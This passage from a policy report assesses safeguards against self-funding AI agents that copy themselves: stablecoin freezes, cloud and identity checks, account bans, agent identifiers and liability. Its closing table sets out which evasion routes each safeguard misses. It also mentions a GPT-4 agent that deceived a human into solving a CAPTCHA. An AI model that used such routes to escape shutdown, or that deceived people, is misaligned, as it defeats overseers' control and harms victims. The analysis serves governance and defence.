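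A theft on 1 April 2026 showed the effect Circle's policy can have. Hackers thought to be working for North Korea had spent months winning the trust of staff at Drift, a crypto trading platform. According to Fortune (2026), they approached the team at a conference and posed as a trading firm. They stole several cryptocurrencies, converted them into USDC and moved the tokens to another blockchain. Crowdfund Insider's *Drift Hack Fallout* reports that this took more than 100 transactions during American business hours, and that a blockchain investigator counted about six hours in which Circle could have acted.

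DL News (2026) puts the total stolen at about $295 million. The thieves got away with only $230 million because smaller companies froze some of the rest. A former Drift trader has sued Circle for doing nothing. Circle acknowledges that "the tools to intervene more rapidly exist" but argues that the law doesn't yet support using them that way. It wants a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that act quickly against illicit activity.

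A fraud case in Wisconsin moved far more slowly. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that someone calling herself Lenora texted a man unexpectedly around May 2025 and led him to believe they were in a relationship. She persuaded him to convert part of his savings to USDC and put it into a fake investment platform. In August a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, which happened to still be there, and Circle did so immediately. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases around the country in which Circle refused a police request or a court order came too late.

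Getting the money back was harder. In December a judge ordered Circle to invalidate the frozen tokens and send the same amount to the sheriff's office. Circle said it had no technical way to do this, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint. Tether can destroy tokens in a suspect's wallet and issue new ones, and says it has reissued $1.1 billion this way. The difference hardly matters for stopping an agent, which can't pay for a server with frozen tokens either way.

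Freezes sometimes come too late. Wu and colleagues examined freezes of USDT and USDC on the Ethereum blockchain from November 2017 to August 2025, covering more than $1.5 billion. At least 7.3 percent of the sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the sanctioned USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These are shares of addresses, not of the money involved, so they don't measure how much escaped. Freezing an empty address can still hurt an agent that has given it to customers, because the agent can no longer spend any USDT or USDC that arrives there.

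Tether has been freezing more money. In 2025 it froze about $1.26 billion across 4,163 addresses, according to an analysis by the security company BlockSec (Unlock Blockchain, 2026). When the analysis appeared in 2026, Tether was on pace to exceed that amount well before the end of the year. By July 2026, Tether had frozen about $4.7 billion in total, according to ICIJ, while Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen at the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Tether's includes money it has since destroyed or released.

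The 2025 figures average about $300,000 per address, though a few very large freezes raise that average. The Defiant reports that Tether froze $344 million at just two addresses in April 2026. An agent with a month's reserve of $2,250 would hold less than 1 percent of the 2025 average. Police and issuers have limited time, so they are unlikely to prioritize such a wallet unless it is part of a larger investigation.

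The authorities would also need a reason to freeze an agent's funds. Existing freezes usually rest on a suspected crime, sanctions or a civil claim, and an agent that repaired websites competently might involve none of these. Qu and colleagues propose freezing such an agent's funds to enforce its legal obligations, but lawmakers would first have to decide what those obligations were.

### The law in late 2026

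The main US law on stablecoins is the GENIUS Act. Congress passed it in July 2025, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027. It treats licensed issuers as financial institutions, so they must identify their account holders, report suspicious transactions and be able to block or freeze payments that break the law. They may issue tokens only if they have the technology to obey a "lawful order". The Act's text, *119th Congress Public Law 27*, defines this as a valid order under federal law to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer" of their stablecoins. Issuers have so far chosen to build in the ability to freeze tokens, but the Act will require it.

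The definition may not help in cases like the one in Wisconsin, because it refers to orders issued under federal law and the dispute there concerned a state court's warrant. Circle also denies that the Wisconsin court had jurisdiction over it.

US regulators have finished some of the detailed rules for stablecoins, but not those on money laundering and sanctions, which matter most here. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on reserves, redemption and custody. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Two Treasury agencies, FinCEN and OFAC, had proposed that rule in April. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the rule would take effect 12 months after it is finalized,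 so even if the Treasury finalized it in January 2027, stablecoin issuers would have until January 2028 to comply.

Much of the secondary market would fall outside the proposals. Issuers would have to identify only people who deal with them directly, according to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026). The agencies considered requiring checks on everyone who holds a token but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible. Under the April proposal, issuers would also not have to report suspicious activity in the secondary market (KPMG, 2026). Issuers typically sell to exchanges and other large companies, so they usually would not know the identity of an agent whose customers paid it in stablecoins.

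In August the Treasury proposed making exchanges liable under the Act as well, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*. That would put more pressure on the companies most likely to deal with an agent's customers and suppliers. It wouldn't add a check on payments that don't go through a company.

The United States has also dropped two older plans that might have reached further. In 2020 FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses verify customers and file reports when they dealt with privately held wallets. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reports that FinCEN withdrew the plan in August 2024, after strong opposition from the crypto industry. Another 2020 proposal would have sharply lowered the travel rule's threshold for transfers across US borders and explicitly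 covered cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports its withdrawal in November 2026. Any such threshold is aimed at larger sums than an agent's daily bills.

The European Union has stricter identity rules. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required stablecoin issuers to be authorised since June 2024, and has applied to exchanges and other crypto companies since December 2024. A companion law on transfers of funds has applied the travel rule to crypto transfers of any size since December 2024. When a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from their own wallet, the company must also check that the customer controls it. From July 2027, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will ban crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts. None of these laws requires a person to register before creating a wallet, and two people or two agents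 can still pay each other directly.

Existing payment law has no separate category for an AI agent that pays on its own behalf. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, for instance, defines a payer as a natural or legal person. When an agent pays from a company's bank account, the company is the payer and the agent is its tool. But when an agent whose founder has abandoned it pays from its own wallet, it is unclear who the payer is, because no person fits the definition.

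### How much the controls stop

The best available evidence on how well these controls work comes from criminals, who have been trying to evade them for years. FinCEN and OFAC quote the Financial Action Task Force's observation that most illicit activity on blockchains now probably uses stablecoins. Criminals evidently prefer a steady price and easy conversion into dollars, even though a company can freeze the tokens. If freezes were likely, more criminals would presumably use something else.

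Nobody knows what share of illicit money the freezes catch, because nobody knows the total. In the Drift theft, smaller companies kept about 22 percent from the thieves, but that case was huge and public. ICIJ found that Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had used Tether's stablecoin to move at least $1.4 billion, some of it after the United States had named the group a money-laundering organisation. Tether froze less than that, $1.26 billion, in total in 2025. The figures cover different periods, and the same money can move several times, but the comparison suggests that freezes miss a lot of illicit money.

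*StableAML* (2026), a study of methods for detecting money laundering, observes that freezes trap criminal funds but also lead offenders to send money through extra wallets and services. The extra steps take time and money, so a control can reduce a criminal's profit even when it doesn't catch the payment.

A self-funding agent may be less able than a thief to bear such losses. The Drift hackers lost about a fifth of what they stole and still had $230 million. A copy that takes in $77 a day and spends $75 would start losing money if controls stopped 3 percent of its income. An agent that lived by fraud might spend far less for each dollar it took, so it could afford to lose much more. Financial controls might therefore put an honest agent out of business while a dishonest one carried on, unless complaints from its victims got it shut down.

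The controls would have least effect on agents that barely use money, such as a worm running on hijacked computers.

### The cost to honest users

Faster and broader freezes would also hit more people who have done nothing wrong. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a civil lawsuit that a court had sealed, so the affected businesses couldn't find out why. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that the wallets belonged to apparently unconnected exchanges, casinos and currency services. Circle later released at least one, which held 130,966 USDC. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that the freeze also hit a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Customers' withdrawals through the bridge had been stuck for more than 32 hours when AMLBot published its report.

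The Drift theft happened days after these freezes, and critics said Circle did too little about it. In both cases Circle followed its policy of acting on legal orders, because a court had ordered the earlier freezes but nobody had yet ordered one for the Drift theft. A safe harbour would let Circle act faster against thieves, but it would also make errors more likely, since the company would have less time to investigate. Circle would need a quick way for people to appeal.

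It is hard to tell how often issuers freeze addresses by mistake. According to BlockSec, Tether later unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it froze in 2025, or about 150. That may be because nearly all the freezes were justified, or because many people didn't know how to challenge one or had too little money at stake to pay a lawyer. An honest business run by an AI agent for a human owner would have the same difficulty challenging a freeze, and might lose customers before anyone reviewed its case.

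Stricter identity checks on every wallet would stop some people from receiving money cheaply from relatives abroad. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of who they are, and many others, such as refugees, have documents that banks won't accept. The checks would be only a small obstacle to a founder with a passport who wanted to launch an agent.

Limiting account size could be fairer to these people. Some countries let customers with few documents open basic accounts, provided their balances and transfers stay small. A limit of a few hundred dollars a month would cover many family remittances but not the $2,250 that a very active agent spends on inference. An agent could evade the limit by opening many accounts, so the bank would still need a way to tell whether the same customer controlled them.

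## Safeguards on accounts, computing and identity

A self-funding agent needs accounts as well as money, and companies can refuse to open those accounts or can close them later. Even if its customers pay in cryptocurrency, the agent has to get a server, an email address and usually access to a model from companies that provide them. These companies check different things, and most ask for less information than a bank does.

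### The accounts an agent needs

| Account | Who checks | What they usually check | What one closure would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model provider | Email, phone number or payment method, and sometimes an identity document | Every copy that uses the account |
| Cloud server | Hosting company | Email and payment method | Copies running there, and any data stored nowhere else |
| Work platform | Marketplace or its payment company | Legal identity, often before the first payout | Access to clients, ratings and perhaps unpaid earnings |
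| Email | Email provider | Often a phone number | Contact with customers, and password resets for other accounts |
| Phone number | Phone company | An identity document in many countries | Login codes for other accounts |
| Domain name | Registrar that sells the name | Contact details, including a working email or phone number | The agent's website and any email addresses that use the name |

Email and phone accounts cost little, but losing one can lock an agent out of several others. Most of the checks in the table only show that someone can receive a message or make a payment, not who they are or whether they are a person.

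In the simple growth model, checks at sign-up raise the cost of a new copy. A copy that has a surplus of $2 a day and lasts 45 days adds $90 to its lineage's pooled savings. If a new copy costs $60, the population grows, but it would shrink if the checks added more than $30 to that cost. If each copy instead had a surplus of $6 a day from fraud and lasted just as long, the checks would have to add more than $210. Copies could also share an account and split the cost of opening it, but closing that account would then stop all of them.

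### How AI does on identity checks

RepliBench tested whether models could pass a simple identity check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity document. Every model failed, and many of the attempts were crude drawings of a card. The AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since it ran the test.

The institute reported the later rise in success, from 5 to 60 percent, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. That score combines 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The institute tracks skills such as passing identity checks and buying compute, but a combined score can't show whether any model passed the identity check.

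These tasks are simplified, since a commercial identity check may also require live video or compare the document with official records. But the models tested are more than a year old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models could do.

An agent may not need to fake a document. The institute concluded that models would struggle to use ordinary financial services "without human enablers", but a founder or paid helper could be such an enabler.

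### Identity checks by cloud companies

The United States has considered requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but only foreign ones. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule because hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones, which made them hard for investigators to identify. In October 2023 President Biden expanded the plan to also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

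The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. According to the consultancy Ankura, companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, and means and source of payment. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule would have covered services that relay internet traffic or help browsers find a website, as well as servers.

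The department had asked for comments in 2021. Cloud companies said they had no standard set of questions for new customers but normally required an email address and a payment method. Some commenters thought skilled hackers would avoid the checks. Most expected the checks to be expensive, and others worried about conflicts with privacy law or about losing customers to foreign companies. The department responded by letting companies with good programmes against abuse apply for an exemption.

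The proposed rule was never adopted. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also records it as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats that order as a working precedent for identity checks on cloud customers, but the order only required the department to propose a rule.

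In November 2026 the United States adopted a different rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get round restrictions on buying the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

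The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, counts for about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. An agent that ran a small open-weight model on one GPU, or even a very large model on 72 GPUs, would fall far below it. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and an agent without an owner has no headquarters.

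Some other countries already require more. Since 2022, India has required cloud companies and data centres to keep verified names and contact details for their customers. China requires people to give their real identity when they register for phone service, internet access or a domain name. Differences like these weaken any national rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one cloud company can spread its computing over others, including some in other countries. An agent could do this more easily than an AI developer, because it may need only one chip, while a developer needs thousands working together.

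### How model providers find and ban accounts

An agent that rents its model depends on a company that can see what the agent asks the model to do. Anthropic (2026) describes a team that builds automated systems to detect violations of the company's policies. Anthropic can warn users, or suspend or close their accounts, for reasons that include breaking its usage policy or terms of service and using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it.

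Anthropic is banning many more accounts than before. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its August 2025 figures, and 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, as 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports. One person can open many accounts, so these figures don't measure how many people were banned. They also include bans for every reason, so they don't show how many accounts belonged to fraudsters, how many to people in unsupported countries, or whether any belonged to a self-funding agent.

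Bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Users appealed 398,000 of the latest bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or 10.6 percent, up from 3.3 percent in the previous six months. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken at the same rate, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But a ban can harm a developer whose work depends on Claude, and an honest business that runs its service through an agent could lose that service overnight.

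Companies also investigate groups of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed institute in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work, and to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the institute. The operators had tried to hide their location. The material they published revealed the campaign, which a check at sign-up might have missed.

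The same approach could find an agent that committed fraud. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to scam operations in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams among the seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Where appropriate, Anthropic shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies, which could make it harder for a banned agent to move to another provider. Investigators would have much less to find if an agent earned its money honestly by repairing websites.

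Enforcing usage rules costs AI companies money. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. A provider that ignored violations could keep such customers, at least until a regulator intervened or a scandal forced it to act.

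PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was also preparing to go beyond contact details and ask some users for a government identity document and, in some cases, a selfie. Checking everyone who uses a model would be harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that identity checks suit the training of large models, where a few identifiable customers commit to long jobs. People use finished models through huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and an agent's requests would be a tiny part of that traffic.

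None of this applies to an agent that runs on downloaded weights, because it has no account with the model's developer. If another company hosts the open-weight model, that company can still ban the agent. If the agent runs the model on a rented server, only the server's owner can stop it.

### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier would work somewhat like a car's number plate. A registry would record which person or company was responsible for each agent. The agent would attach a digital signature to its requests, and a website could check the signature before dealing with the agent. If the agent caused harm, the registry could name the responsible party or cancel the identifier.

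Some organisations already use parts of this system. The card networks let merchants check whether a shopping agent is recognised. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and rules, describes guidance issued in October 2025 by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which calls on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and give those agents credentials that soon expire. An abandoned agent would lose its access once its credentials expired and nobody renewed them.

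The United States has no federal law on AI identity, although its standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, wants agents to have digital IDs, but he said the government didn't yet have a single system for identifying agents across its departments. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) found that businesses' ways of checking who an agent is, and whether it has permission to buy things, had not kept pace with interest in using agents.

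A rogue agent has no reason to carry an identifier. Identifiers would stop it only if websites turned away automated visitors without one, which would also block many harmless programs. An agent could also rent an identifier from a person or steal one. Countries might not recognise one another's identifiers, and their rules on AI already conflict. According to *AI Identity*, an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still violate China's rules on labelling AI content.

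### Proving that an account holder is a person

If websites can't reliably recognise agents, they could ask people to prove that they are human. The usual test is a CAPTCHA, which Qu and colleagues suggest using in sensitive settings. It is cheap, but it only shows that somebody or something solved a puzzle at that moment. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-4 agent got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

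A personhood credential is a stronger version of the same idea. An issuer, such as a government, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person stores the credential on their phone. When they open an account on a website, the phone sends a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. The website also receives a code that is always the same for that person on that website but different on every other website. The website can therefore refuse them a second account without learning their name or tracking them across other websites.

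If a website allowed only one account per credential, a lineage of a hundred copies that each needed an account would have to find a hundred willing or deceived people, whereas it would need none if the site accepted ordinary email addresses. But people might lend their credentials for money. If that cost $25, the median price of a task on RentAHuman, a new copy in the simple growth model would cost $85 instead of $60. This is still below the $90 that each copy earns over its life, so the population would keep growing, though much more slowly. Suspending lent credentials would raise the price, because lenders would risk losing their own access.

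Credentials of this kind are in use, but few websites require them. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues one after scanning a person's eyes. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans in the country. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets that will let people prove single facts, such as their age, without giving their name.

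A poorly designed credential could let the issuer track people across websites, and even a well-designed one would give the issuer power over who could open an account. Requiring credentials would also exclude people who lack official documents or a suitable phone. Limiting the requirement to activities where automated accounts do the most harm, such as renting many servers at once, would exclude fewer people.

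### Alerts on unusual purchases of servers

A lineage has to obtain a machine for each new copy, and Qu and colleagues propose watching for unusual automated purchases. Without knowing anyone's name, a cloud company might notice a new server that downloaded a model, ran it continuously and then opened an account for another server that did the same.

Cloud companies already watch for stolen cards and misuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for these companies to add up each customer's use of AI chips and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. Companies could do this without reading customers' data or code, and the paper notes that their billing records contain much of the information they would need.

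That proposal is meant to catch developers training large models. One GPU running all month uses about 720 chip-hours, while a training run large enough to trigger the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order would need tens of millions. Alerts for agents would therefore have to be based on patterns of behaviour rather than total computing use.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that harmful uses of AI would stand out from ordinary ones. Many companies have software that automatically rents more servers when demand rises, so an agent renting servers might not look unusual. Suppose a hundred of a cloud company's million customers were self-funding agents, and its alert system caught 90 percent of them but also flagged 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 legitimate customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged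 accounts would belong to an agent. Closing every flagged account would be unreasonable, but asking those customers to speak to an employee might be acceptable.

The company could reduce false alarms by examining what customers were doing on its servers. That would be much more intrusive, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially practical. Alerts work best when companies share them, because an agent that rents each server from a different company may never look unusual to any of them. But shared lists of suspicious customers could spread one company's mistake to all the others.

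### Duties to disclose that one is an AI

Lawmakers have adopted disclosure more widely than the other proposals. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial nature in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Another California law, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), requires AI-generated media to carry information about its origin.

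Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would let a shop owner decide whether to hire one, and would give work platforms a clear reason to close the account of an agent that lied. An honest agent might not lose many customers, because research suggests that labels don't make AI messages less persuasive. A dishonest agent would ignore the duty. Since the duty falls on companies and people, there would be no one to punish if that agent had no owner.

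### When nobody owns the agent

Courts generally treat an AI system as a product or tool and look for the people responsible. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a federal judge in 2025 allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The founder of a self-funding agent would be the obvious person to sue, and their accounts could help a court find them.

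This link weakens over time, because once an agent and its descendants have rewritten their methods, the founder may argue that nobody could have foreseen what a later copy did. Lawmakers could respond by making founders liable for any harm their agents cause, even if the founders weren't careless. This would discourage people from releasing agents as experiments, but it would also discourage some useful work, since developers might be responsible for decades for software they no longer controlled. And it would do little for victims if the founder had died, couldn't be found or had no money.

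Compulsory insurance is one possible safeguard. A hosting company could require proof of insurance before renting a server to an agent, as some countries do before registering a car. But insurers would struggle to set a price because they have almost no record of the harm such agents cause, and few would insure an agent that no one could switch off.

A bond is simpler. The founder or agent deposits money in advance, and victims can claim against it. In the simple growth model, a bond of $500 for each copy would raise the cost of a new copy from $60 to $560. With a surplus of $2 a day, copies would need to last more than 280 days on average, instead of 30, for the population to grow, unless they got their bonds back. The rule could therefore prevent an honest lineage from growing even if it never harmed anyone, while a lineage could avoid the bond by using hosts that don't require one.

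Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality for agents. This would let victims sue the agent itself, but any compensation from it would depend on what it owned. Seizing a month's reserve of $2,250 would repay less than 1 percent of a loss like the $381,000 in the Wisconsin case. Victims would often still need a claim against the founder or whoever benefited. Qu and colleagues would preserve such claims, especially where those people had omitted legally required safeguards.

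Courts may be able to seize an agent's money without giving the agent legal personality. In American civil forfeiture cases, prosecutors can sue the property itself when they believe it is linked to a crime, even if they don't know who owns it. A judge can also order a hosting company to shut down a server. Legal personality would be more useful in cases without a crime, such as when an agent breaks a contract to repair a website. No legal system currently gives AI agents legal personality, and *AI Identity* found that countries can't yet agree even on how an agent should identify itself.

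### Which safeguards stop which agents

All these measures work only if the agent needs something from a company or a person. Anthropic's device study warned about agents running on hijacked devices. Such an agent might have no account to close, no purchase to flag and no money to seize. Stopping it would require repairing the devices, disconnecting them or replacing those that no longer get security updates.

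| Safeguard | In use in late 2026? | Agent it can stop or slow | Agent it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at sign-up | Yes, at banks and some other companies | A runaway model without human help | One whose founder or helper passes the check |
| Account bans by model providers | Yes | One that rents its model and breaks the rules | One running downloaded weights |
| Shutdown by a hosting company | Yes | One that runs on a single rented server | A lineage spread over several hosts |
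| Freezing stablecoins | Yes | One that keeps its money in them and comes to investigators' attention | One that uses other money, or none |
| Alerts on server purchases | Partly, for fraud and misuse | A lineage that copies itself quickly with one company | One that grows slowly across many companies |
| Agent identifiers | Partly, in payment schemes and guidance | A commercial agent that drifts, once its owner or the registry cancels the identifier | One that deals with websites that don't ask for an identifier |
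| Personhood credentials | Yes, but few websites require them | A lineage that needs many separate accounts | One with enough human helpers |
| AI disclosure duties | Yes, in the EU and California | A commercial agent that hides what it is, if its owner can be held to account | A fraudulent agent with no traceable owner |
| Founder's liability | Yes, under ordinary law | One whose founder fears a lawsuit | One whose founder is anonymous or has nothing to lose |
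| Compulsory insurance or bonds | No | One with a small surplus | One that uses hosts that don't require them |
| Legal personality with seizable assets | No | One with substantial savings | One with little money |
| Repairing or disconnecting infected devices | Yes, but unevenly | One living on hijacked devices that buys nothing, which no other safeguard here can stop | One that pays for its own servers |
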